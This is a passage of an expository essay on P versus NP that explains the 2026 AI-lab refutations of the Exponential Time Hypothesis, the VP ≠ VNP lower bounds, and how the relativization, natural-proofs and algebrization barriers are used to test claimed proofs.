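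Even so, one of the two statements would be true. Either some fast program would solve 3-SAT but the axioms couldn't prove it both fast and correct, or no fast program would solve 3-SAT but the axioms couldn't prove that. P versus NP is also unlikely to follow the history of the continuum hypothesis, whose independence proof Paul Cohen completed in 1963 with forcing, a technique that builds new universes of sets. Forcing can't change the truth of a statement that is only about whole numbers and finite computations, and P = NP is such a statement.

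Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi argued that the most robust kind of independence would make P ≠ NP nearly false. Suppose that P ≠ NP is true, and that some ordinary function of a program's length and time limit, such as a tower of exponentials, always exceeds the length of the shortest formula on which the program fails. Then "every program fails within this bound" is a true statement of the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture, and adding it to the axioms would let us prove P ≠ NP. So if P ≠ NP remains unprovable even after we add all true statements of that form, no such bound can exist. Some programs would then fail only on formulas far too long to write down.

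### Why good SAT solvers prove nothing

Companies use SAT solvers every day to check chip designs and software, often on formulas with millions of variables. Most of these solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats this until it satisfies the formula or reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to an earlier guess.

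This success is not evidence of a polynomial bound, and we know that these solvers don't have one. Each clause they learn follows from earlier clauses by *resolution*, the rule that derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not-x). A run that ends in "unsatisfiable" therefore gives a resolution proof. In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas which state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. They are unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes, but Haken proved that every resolution proof of this has exponential length. The solvers therefore need exponential time on these formulas, however well they choose their guesses.

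Haken's theorem is a correct lower bound, but it is too narrow to prove P ≠ NP because it covers only one method. A program that can count recognises the pigeonhole formulas as unsatisfiable at once. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks work well on all the problems we care about.

### A slightly subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT

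In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the formula. Algorithms had long beaten the 2ⁿ steps of exhaustive search, but only by reducing the constant in the exponent. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ, or 2^(0.69n), steps.

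In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT in the time that the previous section gave for OpenAI's,

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The fraction log log n / √(log n) goes to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as determining whether there are any. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input.

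Refuting ETH takes slightly less than this. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that a separate algorithm for each c is enough, even if no single algorithm works for all of them. Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof gives, for every fixed ε > 0, an algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial.

#### How the algorithm works

The algorithms begin with *sparsification*, an older technique that reduces the number of clauses. Suppose 100 clauses all contain the literal x. If x is true, all 100 are satisfied and we can delete them. If x is false, each shrinks to two literals. Splitting the formula repeatedly in this way replaces it with a list of formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. For any δ > 0, we can keep the list to 2^(δn) formulas, although a smaller δ leaves more clauses in each. We can also ensure that no assignment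 satisfies two formulas on the list, so the number of satisfying assignments for the original is the sum of the numbers for the formulas on the list.

The next step writes the count as a sum of products. We divide the clauses into groups and give each group a table with one entry for each way of setting its variables. The entry is 1 if those values satisfy all clauses in the group, and 0 otherwise. For any assignment to all the variables, we multiply the matching entries from the tables. The product is 1 if the assignment satisfies the whole formula and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the products over all assignments is the number of satisfying assignments. In the three-clause formula from the previous section, each clause can be its own group. Each table then has eight entries, one of which is 0. The three zeros belong to different assignments, so the sum is 8 − 3 = 5.

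We can calculate such sums without checking every assignment. Suppose there are three groups, each pair of groups shares λ variables, and no variable occurs in all three. With N = 2^λ, each table is an N × N matrix, and adding the diagonal entries of the product of the three matrices gives the sum. There are N³ assignments, but fast matrix multiplication takes only about N^2.37 steps. Since n = 3λ, this reduces the time from 2ⁿ to about 2^(0.79n), which is still exponential. The new algorithms have to keep lowering the constant in the exponent as n grows.

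Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's version does this. It uses a large number K of groups, with a string of shared bits for each pair. Each group gets its own copy of its shared bits, and the sum includes a factor that is 1 if two copies agree and 0 if they don't. For single bits a and b, this factor equals

½ (1 + (−1)ᵃ × (−1)ᵇ).

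If a = b, the product of the two signs is 1 and the expression is 1. Otherwise the product is −1 and the expression is 0. The formula replaces a link between two groups with a sum of terms in which a and b appear separately. Doing this one bit at a time doesn't reduce the work, because each bit doubles the number of terms. Anthropic's algorithm instead rewrites the links in a set of pairs together, as a signed sum in which each term has its own efficient order of calculation. It then merges groups and repeats the process on the merged problem.

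With only four groups the gain is small. The sum has N⁶ terms, and any method that uses one fixed order of merging tables needs at least N⁴ steps. Majdoddin calculates that one round of signed sums needs about N^3.93 steps with current methods for matrix multiplication. The gain grows with repetition, because each additional level squares K and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. After r levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2ʳ and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(2ʳ), so the exponent is proportional to 1/√(log K). Since K can be as large as a fixed power of the number of clauses m, this gives a running time of 2^O(m/√(log m)). The extra log log n in the bound for general formulas comes from the clauses that sparsification leaves behind.

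OpenAI's algorithm works differently. According to the abstract that John D. Cook quotes, Kintali's version of it combines sparsification, a limit on how often each variable occurs, a "spectral replacement" and rational interpolation. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof in November, which they describe as elementary and self-contained.

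#### How far this is from polynomial time

To compare the new bound with a polynomial, we can set the hidden constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms. The table gives the exponent of 2 in each running time.

| Variables n | Exponent in the new bound | Exponent for n¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | n = 65,536 | 160 |
| 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.75n ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 640 |
| 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 0.5n ≈ 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ | 2,560 |

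With 65,536 variables, the bound is no better than trying every assignment. Halving the exponent takes 2²⁵⁶ variables, which is within a factor of about a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A polynomial running time would reduce the exponent at that size to a few thousand.

The real constants are much worse than 1. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own parameters, that even the faster of its two versions only does exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin lowered the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods on formulas with as many clauses as variables, from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. He also calculates that no algorithm built on the same pattern can beat those methods on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow predicts in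 Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

The algorithm is useless in practice, but it fails to prove P = NP because its bound grows too fast. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that for every fixed c < 1, even 0.99, the new exponent is still larger than n^c once n is large enough. The refutation therefore leaves intact a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In terms of 3-SAT, it states that no algorithm takes only 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. This conjecture also implies P ≠ NP, and many results that relied on ETH still hold with a small change if we assume it instead. For example, ETH implied that 3-SAT restricted to planar formulas, which can be drawn without crossings, needs about 2^√n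 steps. Stearns and Hunt's conjecture still rules out solving it in 2^(n^0.49) steps.

As we saw, other problems in NP may not inherit the speedup if their reductions to 3-SAT add variables. Even a logarithmic factor is too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. A natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new bound makes the exponent roughly n × √(log n) × log log n, which is worse than the n of exhaustive search. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, for the same reason, the new algorithm gives nothing new for subset sum or for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. To get subexponential algorithms for all of NP,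 we would need to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the power of n in the exponent goes to zero, and even that would not prove P = NP.

### VP ≠ VNP

The refutation of ETH is an upper bound that falls far short of proving P = NP. A month later, on 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound that also falls far short of proving P ≠ NP. VP and VNP are counterparts of P and NP in which the task is to calculate a polynomial using only addition and multiplication. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that they differ. OpenAI followed Anthropic within hours, and both companies supplied Lean proofs.

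#### Determinant and permanent

The two central examples are formulas for square tables of numbers. To compute the *permanent*, we pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen numbers, and add up the products over all ways of choosing. The *determinant* is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. With rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 10 and the determinant is −2.

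A matrix of 0s and 1s can record which people can do which jobs, with a row for each person, a column for each job, and a 1 wherever the person can do the job. Its permanent is then the number of ways to give everyone a different job that they can do.

The minus signs make the determinant much easier to calculate. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. For example, subtracting three times the first row from the second turns the rows above into (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. We can repeat this step until there are enough zeros that only one product is left. The method doesn't work for the permanent, because the same step changes it from 10 to −2. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), the determinant of a 30 × 30 table takes on the order of 810,000 operations, while a standard method for the permanent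 takes about 970 billion, and the number for the permanent roughly doubles with each extra row and column.

#### The two classes and the new bounds

An *algebraic circuit* starts from variables and constants and combines them by addition and multiplication, reusing intermediate results as often as needed. *VP* contains the families of polynomials that have circuits of polynomial size, as long as the number of variables and the degree are also polynomial in n. The determinant belongs to VP, because there is a way to calculate it without the divisions that row subtraction normally requires. *VNP* contains the families that we can write as

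f(x) = Σ g(x, e), summed over all strings e of m bits,

where g is in VP and m is polynomial in n. The string e plays a role similar to that of a certificate in NP, except that we add up over all strings instead of asking whether a good one exists. The permanent belongs to VNP, and Valiant showed that it is complete for the class, in the sense that every family in VNP is a special case of a permanent of polynomial size. So VP = VNP exactly when the permanent has circuits of polynomial size.

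This holds over every number system except those of *characteristic 2*, where 1 + 1 = 0. There, −1 equals 1, so the signs make no difference and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to calculate. A proof that VP ≠ VNP in characteristic 2 therefore has to use a different polynomial. The new lower bounds for the permanent apply in every characteristic other than 2.

Anthropic proved that circuits for the n × n permanent need size exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". OpenAI's bound is exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). If we again set the constant to 1 and use powers of 2, Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), which is n⁴ at n = 2⁶⁴ and n¹⁰ at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound reaches n⁴ only at n = 2²⁵⁶. Both eventually exceed every fixed power of n, which is all the conjecture requires, but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best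 known methods use. They are still a large advance. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, nobody in more than forty years had proved a bound for the permanent beyond the order of n² log n.

One consequence concerns attempts to write a permanent as a determinant. For a 2 × 2 table this is easy, since changing b to −b turns the determinant ad − bc into the permanent ad + bc. For larger tables, this requires a bigger determinant. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that this determinant must now also have size at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)).

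According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof splits into two cases. One uses an argument about rank, the number of independent rows in a matrix. The other uses *diagonalisation*, the old technique of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place.

#### Why the result doesn't give P ≠ NP

If the circuit version of P ≠ NP is true, meaning that 3-SAT has no Boolean circuits of polynomial size, then VP ≠ VNP is also true, although for some number systems the proof assumes a further conjecture. Proving VP ≠ VNP is therefore a natural first step, but no one has shown that VP ≠ VNP implies P ≠ NP.

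The main obstacle is that an algebraic circuit has a harder task than a Boolean one. It must produce the right polynomial, and therefore the right value for all numbers, while a program that receives only 0s and 1s has to be right only on those inputs. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but they agree when x is 0 or 1. Many polynomials agree with the permanent on all tables of 0s and 1s, and the new bounds don't rule out that one of them is easy to calculate. A program can also choose its next step by inspecting individual bits, which has no counterpart in a circuit of additions and multiplications.

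In the same post, Fortnow gives another sign that algebraic circuits may be much weaker. Deciding whether a two-layer Boolean formula of ANDs and ORs can ever be true is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial, which is easy if we allow random choices. We plug in random numbers and check whether the result is zero. If we choose each number at random from 10,000 possibilities, a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 gives zero with probability at most 1 in 100, and a few repetitions make an error very unlikely.

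Even a perfect translation of VP ≠ VNP into Boolean terms would not settle P versus NP. The translated statement would be that certain counting problems have no polynomial-size circuits whose longest chain of gates is of order (log n)². Fortnow considers this a major separation, but weaker than the statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits. Counting solutions can be much harder than determining whether one exists. For example, the permanent can count the ways to give everyone a different suitable job. This counting problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether any such assignment exists.

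## Known limits on proof methods, and how they test a claimed proof

A proof of P ≠ NP has to cover all fast programs, including those whose method has no obvious connection to the problem. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Lance Fortnow illustrates this with an "algorithm" for Clique that William Gasarch gave him. It computes the *eigenvalues* of the network's table of friendships, a list of numbers computable in polynomial time. If the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k for some primes p and q, it reports a group of k mutual friends.

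A small network shows that the rule is wrong. If five people stand in a ring and each is friends only with the two next to them, the eigenvalues are about 2, 0.62, 0.62, −1.62 and −1.62. The second and fifth differ by 2.24, which is more than 1/3, so under the rule the ring should contain a group of three mutual friends, but it doesn't. Refuting this rule still leaves infinitely many others. Fortnow writes that nobody knows how to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general except by simulating them, that is, running them step by step inside another program.

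A reader objected in the comments that another theorem also covers every algorithm and has a simple proof. The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm solves it. Suppose a program H solved it. We could write a program D that receives the text of a program M and uses H to determine whether M stops when given its own text. If M stops, D runs forever, and if M doesn't stop, D stops. When given its own text, D stops exactly when it doesn't stop, so H can't exist.

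The objection shows that the infinite number of algorithms to exclude does not by itself prevent a proof. A second reader answered that the halting problem puts no limit on running time, while P ≠ NP is about programs that finish in polynomial time. To see why this difference matters, we can try the same argument with a time limit.

### Diagonalisation with a time limit

The halting proof is a diagonalisation, because D behaves differently from every program M on at least one input. Consider the problem whose yes-inputs are the programs that do not accept their own text within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the program. We can solve it in exponential time by running the program for 2ⁿ steps. If a polynomial-time program A also solved it, we could pad A with useless lines until it needed fewer than 2ⁿ steps on its own text. Then A would accept its own text exactly when it didn't, which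 is impossible.

This proves that P ≠ EXP, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Every problem in NP is also in EXP, by exhaustive search, but the problem we constructed may not be in NP. To prove P ≠ NP in the same way, we would need a problem in NP on which every polynomial-time program makes a mistake. The obvious approach is to run each program and give the opposite answer. But the checking procedure for a problem in NP has a fixed time limit, such as n⁵, so it can't run a program that takes n⁶ steps. A cleverer construction might get around this, but a theorem from 1975 shows that it can't rely on simulation alone.

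### Relativization

An *oracle* is a set of strings that a program can query, learning in one step whether a string is in the set, however hard that would be to compute. The proof that P ≠ EXP still works if we give every program the same oracle, because whenever the simulated program queries the oracle, the simulator can make the same query and pass on the answer. A proof *relativizes* if it still works in this way for every oracle.

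Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that P = NP with some oracle A and P ≠ NP with another oracle B. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ NP with oracle A, which is false. Likewise, a relativizing proof of P = NP would give a false result with oracle B. So no relativizing proof can settle the question.

For A, we can use an oracle that gives the winner, under best play, of a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other trying to make it false. Every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, reduces to this game, so a program with the oracle can solve all those problems in polynomial time. They include every problem in NP with oracle A, because a computer can try the certificates one after another in the same memory and work out the oracle's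 answers there too. So P and NP are equal with oracle A.

For B, we hide at most one string of each length. The problem is to decide, given n, whether B contains a string of length n. The string itself is a certificate for a yes-answer, and one question to the oracle confirms it, so the problem is in NP with oracle B. But a program without the certificate can only guess. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings, and a program that takes n³ steps can check at most a million of them.

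To make every fast program fail, we take the programs one at a time and choose a new length n for each, large enough that the program can't query every string of that length. We run the program and answer no to every query about a string of length n. If its output is that B contains no string of length n, we add one it didn't query to B. If its output is that B does contain one, we leave that length empty, so the program is wrong in both cases.

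The theorem assumes no unproved conjecture and gives a direct test of a claimed proof. Anyone who claims to have proved P ≠ NP should be able to name a step that fails with oracle A, or with oracle B if the claim is P = NP. For example, a fast algorithm for SAT has to use the formula's structure. If it only tries assignments and checks whether they make the formula true, finding a formula's only satisfying assignment is the same as searching for a hidden string.

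Relativization does not rule out arguments that examine individual steps of a computation. The proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, for example, checks a table of the computation's steps through small windows. An oracle's answer can depend on a question that fills hundreds of cells, so no small window can check it. But citing the theorem doesn't make a proof non-relativizing, because the theorem still holds relative to an oracle if formulas may contain clauses that express the oracle's answers.

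The barrier also applies to statements much weaker than P ≠ NP. Christopher Wilson found an oracle relative to which every problem in NP has circuits of size proportional to n. Even a proof that some problem in NP needs circuits with n² gates would therefore have to contain a non-relativizing step.

### Natural proofs

In the 1980s, many researchers turned from simulating programs to analysing circuits gate by gate. They proved strong results about restricted circuits. For example, circuits with a fixed number of layers can't compute *parity* (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd) in polynomial size, even if each gate can take any number of inputs.

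The proof uses a property that separates parity from the functions these circuits can compute. For any such circuit, we can fix most of the inputs, while still leaving many free, so that the output no longer depends on the free ones. But changing a single free input always changes the parity, so no such circuit computes it.

In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that arguments of this form probably can't prove P ≠ NP. The *truth table* of a function lists its output for each of the 2ⁿ inputs of length n. A property of functions is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions.

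- *Constructivity*: we can determine from the truth table whether a function has the property, in time polynomial in the length of the table.
- *Largeness*: a substantial share of all functions on n bits have the property. A share as small as 2^(−cn), for a constant c, is enough.

The property must also be *useful*, meaning that no function with polynomial-size circuits has it. Showing that a function has the property therefore proves a lower bound on its circuit size.

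The property in the parity proof is natural, though useful only against circuits with few layers. For example, a function on 20 bits has the property if fixing ten of them never makes the output constant. We can test all of the roughly 190 million ways to fix ten bits using the function's table of about a million entries. Almost every function has the property. After we fix ten bits of a random function, 1,024 outputs remain, and the probability that they are all equal is 2⁻¹⁰²³. Even with 190 million chances, this practically never happens.

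#### The conflict with cryptography

A *pseudorandom function* looks random to anyone who doesn't know a secret key, but is easy to compute for anyone who does. Cryptographers use such functions to build encryption schemes. Razborov and Rudich assumed that some of them are so secure that, with a key of m bits, telling the function apart from a truly random one takes more than 2^(mᵋ) steps, for some fixed ε > 0.

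Suppose that a natural property were useful against all polynomial-size circuits. Pseudorandom functions have such circuits, so none of them would have the property. If half of all random functions have it, testing for the property distinguishes random functions from pseudorandom ones far better than guessing does. (For smaller shares the argument needs more care.)

The test is also fast enough to contradict the assumption. Suppose the test takes 2²ⁿ steps, and breaking an m-bit key should take 2^√m steps. We choose a key of 100n² bits, so breaking it should take 2¹⁰ⁿ steps. The key is still short enough for the function to have polynomial-size circuits, but the test distinguishes the function from a random one in only 2²ⁿ steps. So a natural proof that 3-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would let us break every pseudorandom function of this kind.

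This barrier depends on an unproved assumption that is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, we could find the secret key quickly, so no pseudorandom function would be secure. The refutation of ETH does not weaken the barrier, because the assumption requires only that an attack take more than 2^(mᵋ) steps for some small ε, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than that. Avi Wigderson also proved, without any assumption, that natural proofs can't show that the discrete logarithm, a problem on which some encryption relies, needs circuits of exponential size.

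To test a claimed proof, we ask which property separates the hard problem from the easy ones, whether random functions have that property (largeness), and how long it takes to detect the property from a truth table. A proof can avoid the barrier if random functions lack the property or if the property can't be detected quickly. For example, Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions on n bits need circuits with about 2ⁿ/n gates, so the property of needing a very large circuit satisfies largeness. But nobody knows how to detect that property without something like a search through all smaller circuits. Shannon proved his result by counting functions and circuits, which doesn't identify any particular hard function. A diagonalisation can avoid the barrier by violating largeness, because it constructs one particular function and doesn't need a property that random functions share.

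### Algebrization

Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier but relativizes. Around 1990, researchers found a technique that doesn't relativize, called *arithmetization*. It replaces a logical formula with a polynomial, using 1 for true and 0 for false. Not-x becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but we can also substitute other numbers. With x = 2 and y = 3, for instance, "x or y" becomes −1.

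These extra values helped to prove a theorem about *interactive proofs*, in which a polynomial-time checker asks a powerful but untrustworthy prover random questions. The theorem is that such a checker can verify the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory, with only a tiny chance of error. If the prover substitutes a wrong polynomial of low degree, it will differ from the right one at most of the points, so a random question is likely to reveal the error. The theorem is false with some oracles, so its proof can't relativize. Later proofs combined arithmetization with diagonalization and avoided both older barriers.

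Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this combination isn't enough for P versus NP either. An ordinary oracle answers questions about strings of 0s and 1s. They added an *extended oracle*, a low-degree polynomial that gives the same answers on those strings but also accepts other numbers as input. A proof that two classes differ *algebrizes* if its conclusion still holds when the class that is supposed to be larger gets the extended oracle and the other gets only the ordinary one. For a proof that one class contains another, the containing class gets the extended oracle. The theorem about interactive proofs algebrizes, as do the other main results from arithmetization.

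Aaronson and Wigderson then found an oracle A such that every problem in NP with the extended version of A is in P with A itself. They also found an oracle B such that some problem in NP with B isn't in P even with the extended version of B. An algebrizing proof of P ≠ NP would contradict the first result, and an algebrizing proof of P = NP would contradict the second.

The first oracle can again be the game from the 1975 theorem, because a computer can also calculate the values of a suitable extension with a polynomial amount of memory. The second again hides a string. The difficulty is that a program can now ask for values at points such as (2, 3), which might reveal something about many strings at once. With two variables, the polynomials we need have the form

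c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃xy.

Suppose that a program queries three points and we always answer 0. Each answer gives one linear equation for the four coefficients, and three such equations can't force all four to be 0. In general there are 2ⁿ coefficients, so after fewer than 2ⁿ queries, some nonzero polynomial still fits all the answers. It is nonzero at some string w of 0s and 1s. We multiply it by a polynomial that is 0 at every other such string and scale the product to equal 1 at w. The result hides exactly one string, w, and is still 0 at every point the program queried.

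Like relativization, this barrier assumes no unproved conjecture. To test a new proof against it, we look for a step that fails when we replace the oracle with its extension. Using polynomials is not enough to avoid the barrier, because it covers the standard ways of using them. It does not rule out proofs that use some further fact about real computations which neither kind of oracle preserves.

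### Testing the argument on easy problems

We can also test an argument without knowing any of these theorems. If it claims to show that 3-SAT is hard, we try the same steps on a similar problem that is in P. If every step still works, the argument must be wrong, because it would also prove that this easier problem is hard. Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, called this probably the most important check historically and was "pretty sure" it had refuted every attempt he had seen.

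| NP-complete problem | Similar problem in P | How to solve the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 2-SAT, with two literals in each clause | Follow the implications: in (x or y), if x is false then y is true |
| 3-SAT | XOR-SAT, in which each condition fixes whether a sum is odd or even | Gaussian elimination |
| Colouring a map with three colours | Colouring it with two | Colour one country, which forces the colours of its neighbours |
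| Clique | Matching, or pairing people with friends | Jack Edmonds's algorithm from the 1960s |

A crude example is the argument that a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments and an algorithm must spend at least one step on each. The same argument would also prove that 2-SAT takes 2ⁿ steps, which is false.

XOR-SAT is a harder test because its formulas look so similar to 3-SAT formulas. Here is a system with four variables, each 0 or 1. We calculate with 1 + 1 = 0, so a sum is 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even.

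x + y + z = 1
x + y + w = 0
x + z + w = 0
y + z + w = 1

We can write each equation as four clauses of three literals. For example, x + y + z = 1 rules out the four assignments with an even sum:

(x or y or z) and (x or not-y or not-z) and (not-x or y or not-z) and (not-x or not-y or z).

The whole system is therefore a 3-SAT formula with 16 clauses. It seems to have the features that make 3-SAT difficult. Knowing one variable in an equation doesn't determine either of the other two. Changing any one variable in a solution breaks all three equations that contain it, so an almost correct assignment may not lead us to a correct one.

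*Gaussian elimination* solves the system anyway, by adding equations to remove one variable at a time. Adding the first equation to the second cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Adding the first to the third cancels x and z and leaves y + w = 1. Now x appears only in the first equation. Adding y + w = 1 to the fourth equation gives z = 0. Then z + w = 1 gives w = 1, y + w = 1 gives y = 0, and the first equation gives x = 1.

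If the equations had contradicted each other, elimination would have produced 0 = 1. For 1,000 equations in 1,000 variables, elimination takes about a billion steps, while exhaustive search could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰. So a proof that 3-SAT is hard can't rely only on solutions being isolated, or on local changes not helping to find them. It has to use a property that 3-SAT has and XOR-SAT lacks.

A correct theorem can fail this test as an argument for P ≠ NP. In 1985, Razborov proved that circuits made only of AND and OR gates need superpolynomial size to solve Clique. For some months this looked like a possible route to P ≠ NP. Adding an edge to a graph can create a clique but never destroy one, so circuits can solve Clique without NOT gates. The remaining step was to show that leaving out NOT gates doesn't make the circuit much larger. But Razborov then proved that matching, which is in P, also needs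 superpolynomial size without NOT gates. Leaving them out can therefore make a circuit much larger, so the theorem about Clique doesn't show that Clique is hard for circuits that have them.

Aaronson also proposes a more demanding version of the test. The argument should fail for every problem that known fast methods can solve, and the author should be able to say where it fails in each case. These methods include linear programming and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems. This version puts Fortnow's difficulty about algorithms of every kind in a form that readers can check, because they can examine a list of known methods but not every possible method.

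### Geometric complexity theory and the VP ≠ VNP proofs

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed *geometric complexity theory* as a long-term programme that could avoid the barriers. Its first target was how large a determinant must be to express the n × n permanent. We replace the entries of an m × m determinant with linear combinations of variables. The resulting polynomials, together with their limits, form a geometric set. If the permanent, adjusted to have the same degree as the determinant, lies outside this set, then no m × m determinant expresses it.

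The programme tries to show that it lies outside by comparing symmetries. Swapping two rows leaves a permanent unchanged but reverses the sign of a determinant. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves only the determinant unchanged. For tables larger than 2 × 2, no other polynomial of the same degree has all the symmetries of the permanent, apart from its constant multiples, and the same is true of the determinant. Almost no other polynomials are determined by their symmetries in this way, so a proof based on this feature would violate largeness. It also shouldn't relativize, because a typical oracle has no such symmetries.

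Aaronson wrote in 2010 that this was the only approach he had seen with serious hopes of accounting for many nontrivial polynomial-time methods, including matching and linear programming. The programme avoids the known barriers, but Mulmuley himself estimated that it might take about 100 years to settle P versus NP. In 2016, Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that the simplest symmetry comparison, a search for a symmetry type that occurs for the permanent but never for the determinant, can't give a superpolynomial bound, but they did not rule out more detailed comparisons.

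The VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026 then answered the programme's first question without using its methods. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow reported that Anthropic's proof contains essentially no algebraic geometry, and that he couldn't say what this means for the programme's future. Aaronson, who stressed how little he had understood so far, described both companies' proofs as a difficult "compression" step followed by a diagonalisation. He expected that the diagonalisation lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier. He did not yet know how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization, though there is probably an explanation for that too.

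It is less clear how much of a barrier there was to avoid. For algebraic circuits, the counterpart of a natural property is an equation in a polynomial's coefficients that is easy to evaluate and holds for every polynomial in VP, but not for most others. Such equations exist for polynomials in VP with small coefficients, so this part of VP has no natural proofs barrier in the usual sense. But the same equations hold for polynomials in VNP with small coefficients. The permanent is one of these, since its coefficients are all 0 or 1, so the equations can't separate it from VP. The new proofs needed a different idea, but they don't show that their idea would overcome the barriers for Boolean circuits. Fortnow writes that the new proofs provide no technique for handling the full power of computation.

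### When a claimed proof passes

A failed test can refute a proof before anyone has found the mistake in it. If the argument works equally well for XOR-SAT, or with oracle A, then some step must be wrong. The natural proofs test is slightly weaker because it assumes that certain pseudorandom functions are secure, as cryptographers believe. An argument that fails it is either wrong or gives a way to break those functions, and in the second case the author could demonstrate the attack.

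Passing a test removes only one reason to reject the proof. An argument may depend on a special feature of 3-SAT that no oracle preserves and still contain a false lemma about that feature. A mistake can even make an argument appear to avoid a barrier, because a false step may well fail with oracle A. Aaronson says in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* that a claim may pass all his quick tests and still be wrong, and that eventually someone has to read the paper.

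A manuscript can also claim to avoid the barriers without showing that it does. *Diagonalization Without Relativization* (Garcia, 2026), a 12-page manuscript from January, states that a technique called "semi-relativization" separates P from NP and avoids all three barriers. According to the abstract, the technique avoids algebrization because it doesn't use arithmetization, and avoids natural proofs because it is non-constructive. But the algebrization barrier covers any argument that still works with extended oracles, whether or not it involves polynomials. And in Razborov and Rudich's theorem, constructivity means that we can quickly detect a property from a truth table, so a proof can be non-constructive in the ordinary sense and still use such a property.

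Checking what else the argument proves is more informative. A real proof of P ≠ NP would probably contain methods that also settle easier open questions, of which there are many, and Aaronson treats the absence of any weaker new result as a warning sign. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow suggests showing that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm, which he thinks should be far easier than proving P ≠ NP but still out of reach.

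A proof of P ≠ NP through circuits needs a superpolynomial lower bound for a problem in NP, and known results for general circuits are far from that. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (November 2026) gives the first superlinear lower bound for E^NP. This class contains all of NP as well as problems that appear much harder, because its programs may run for 2^(cn) steps, for any constant c, and query a SAT oracle. The proof starts from an algorithm that tests circuits for satisfiability and uses a known method to turn it into a lower bound. The result is that some problem in E^NP requires circuits of size at least proportional to n√(log n) at infinitely many input lengths n. If the constant of proportionality is 1, this is only 8n gates at n = 2⁶⁴.

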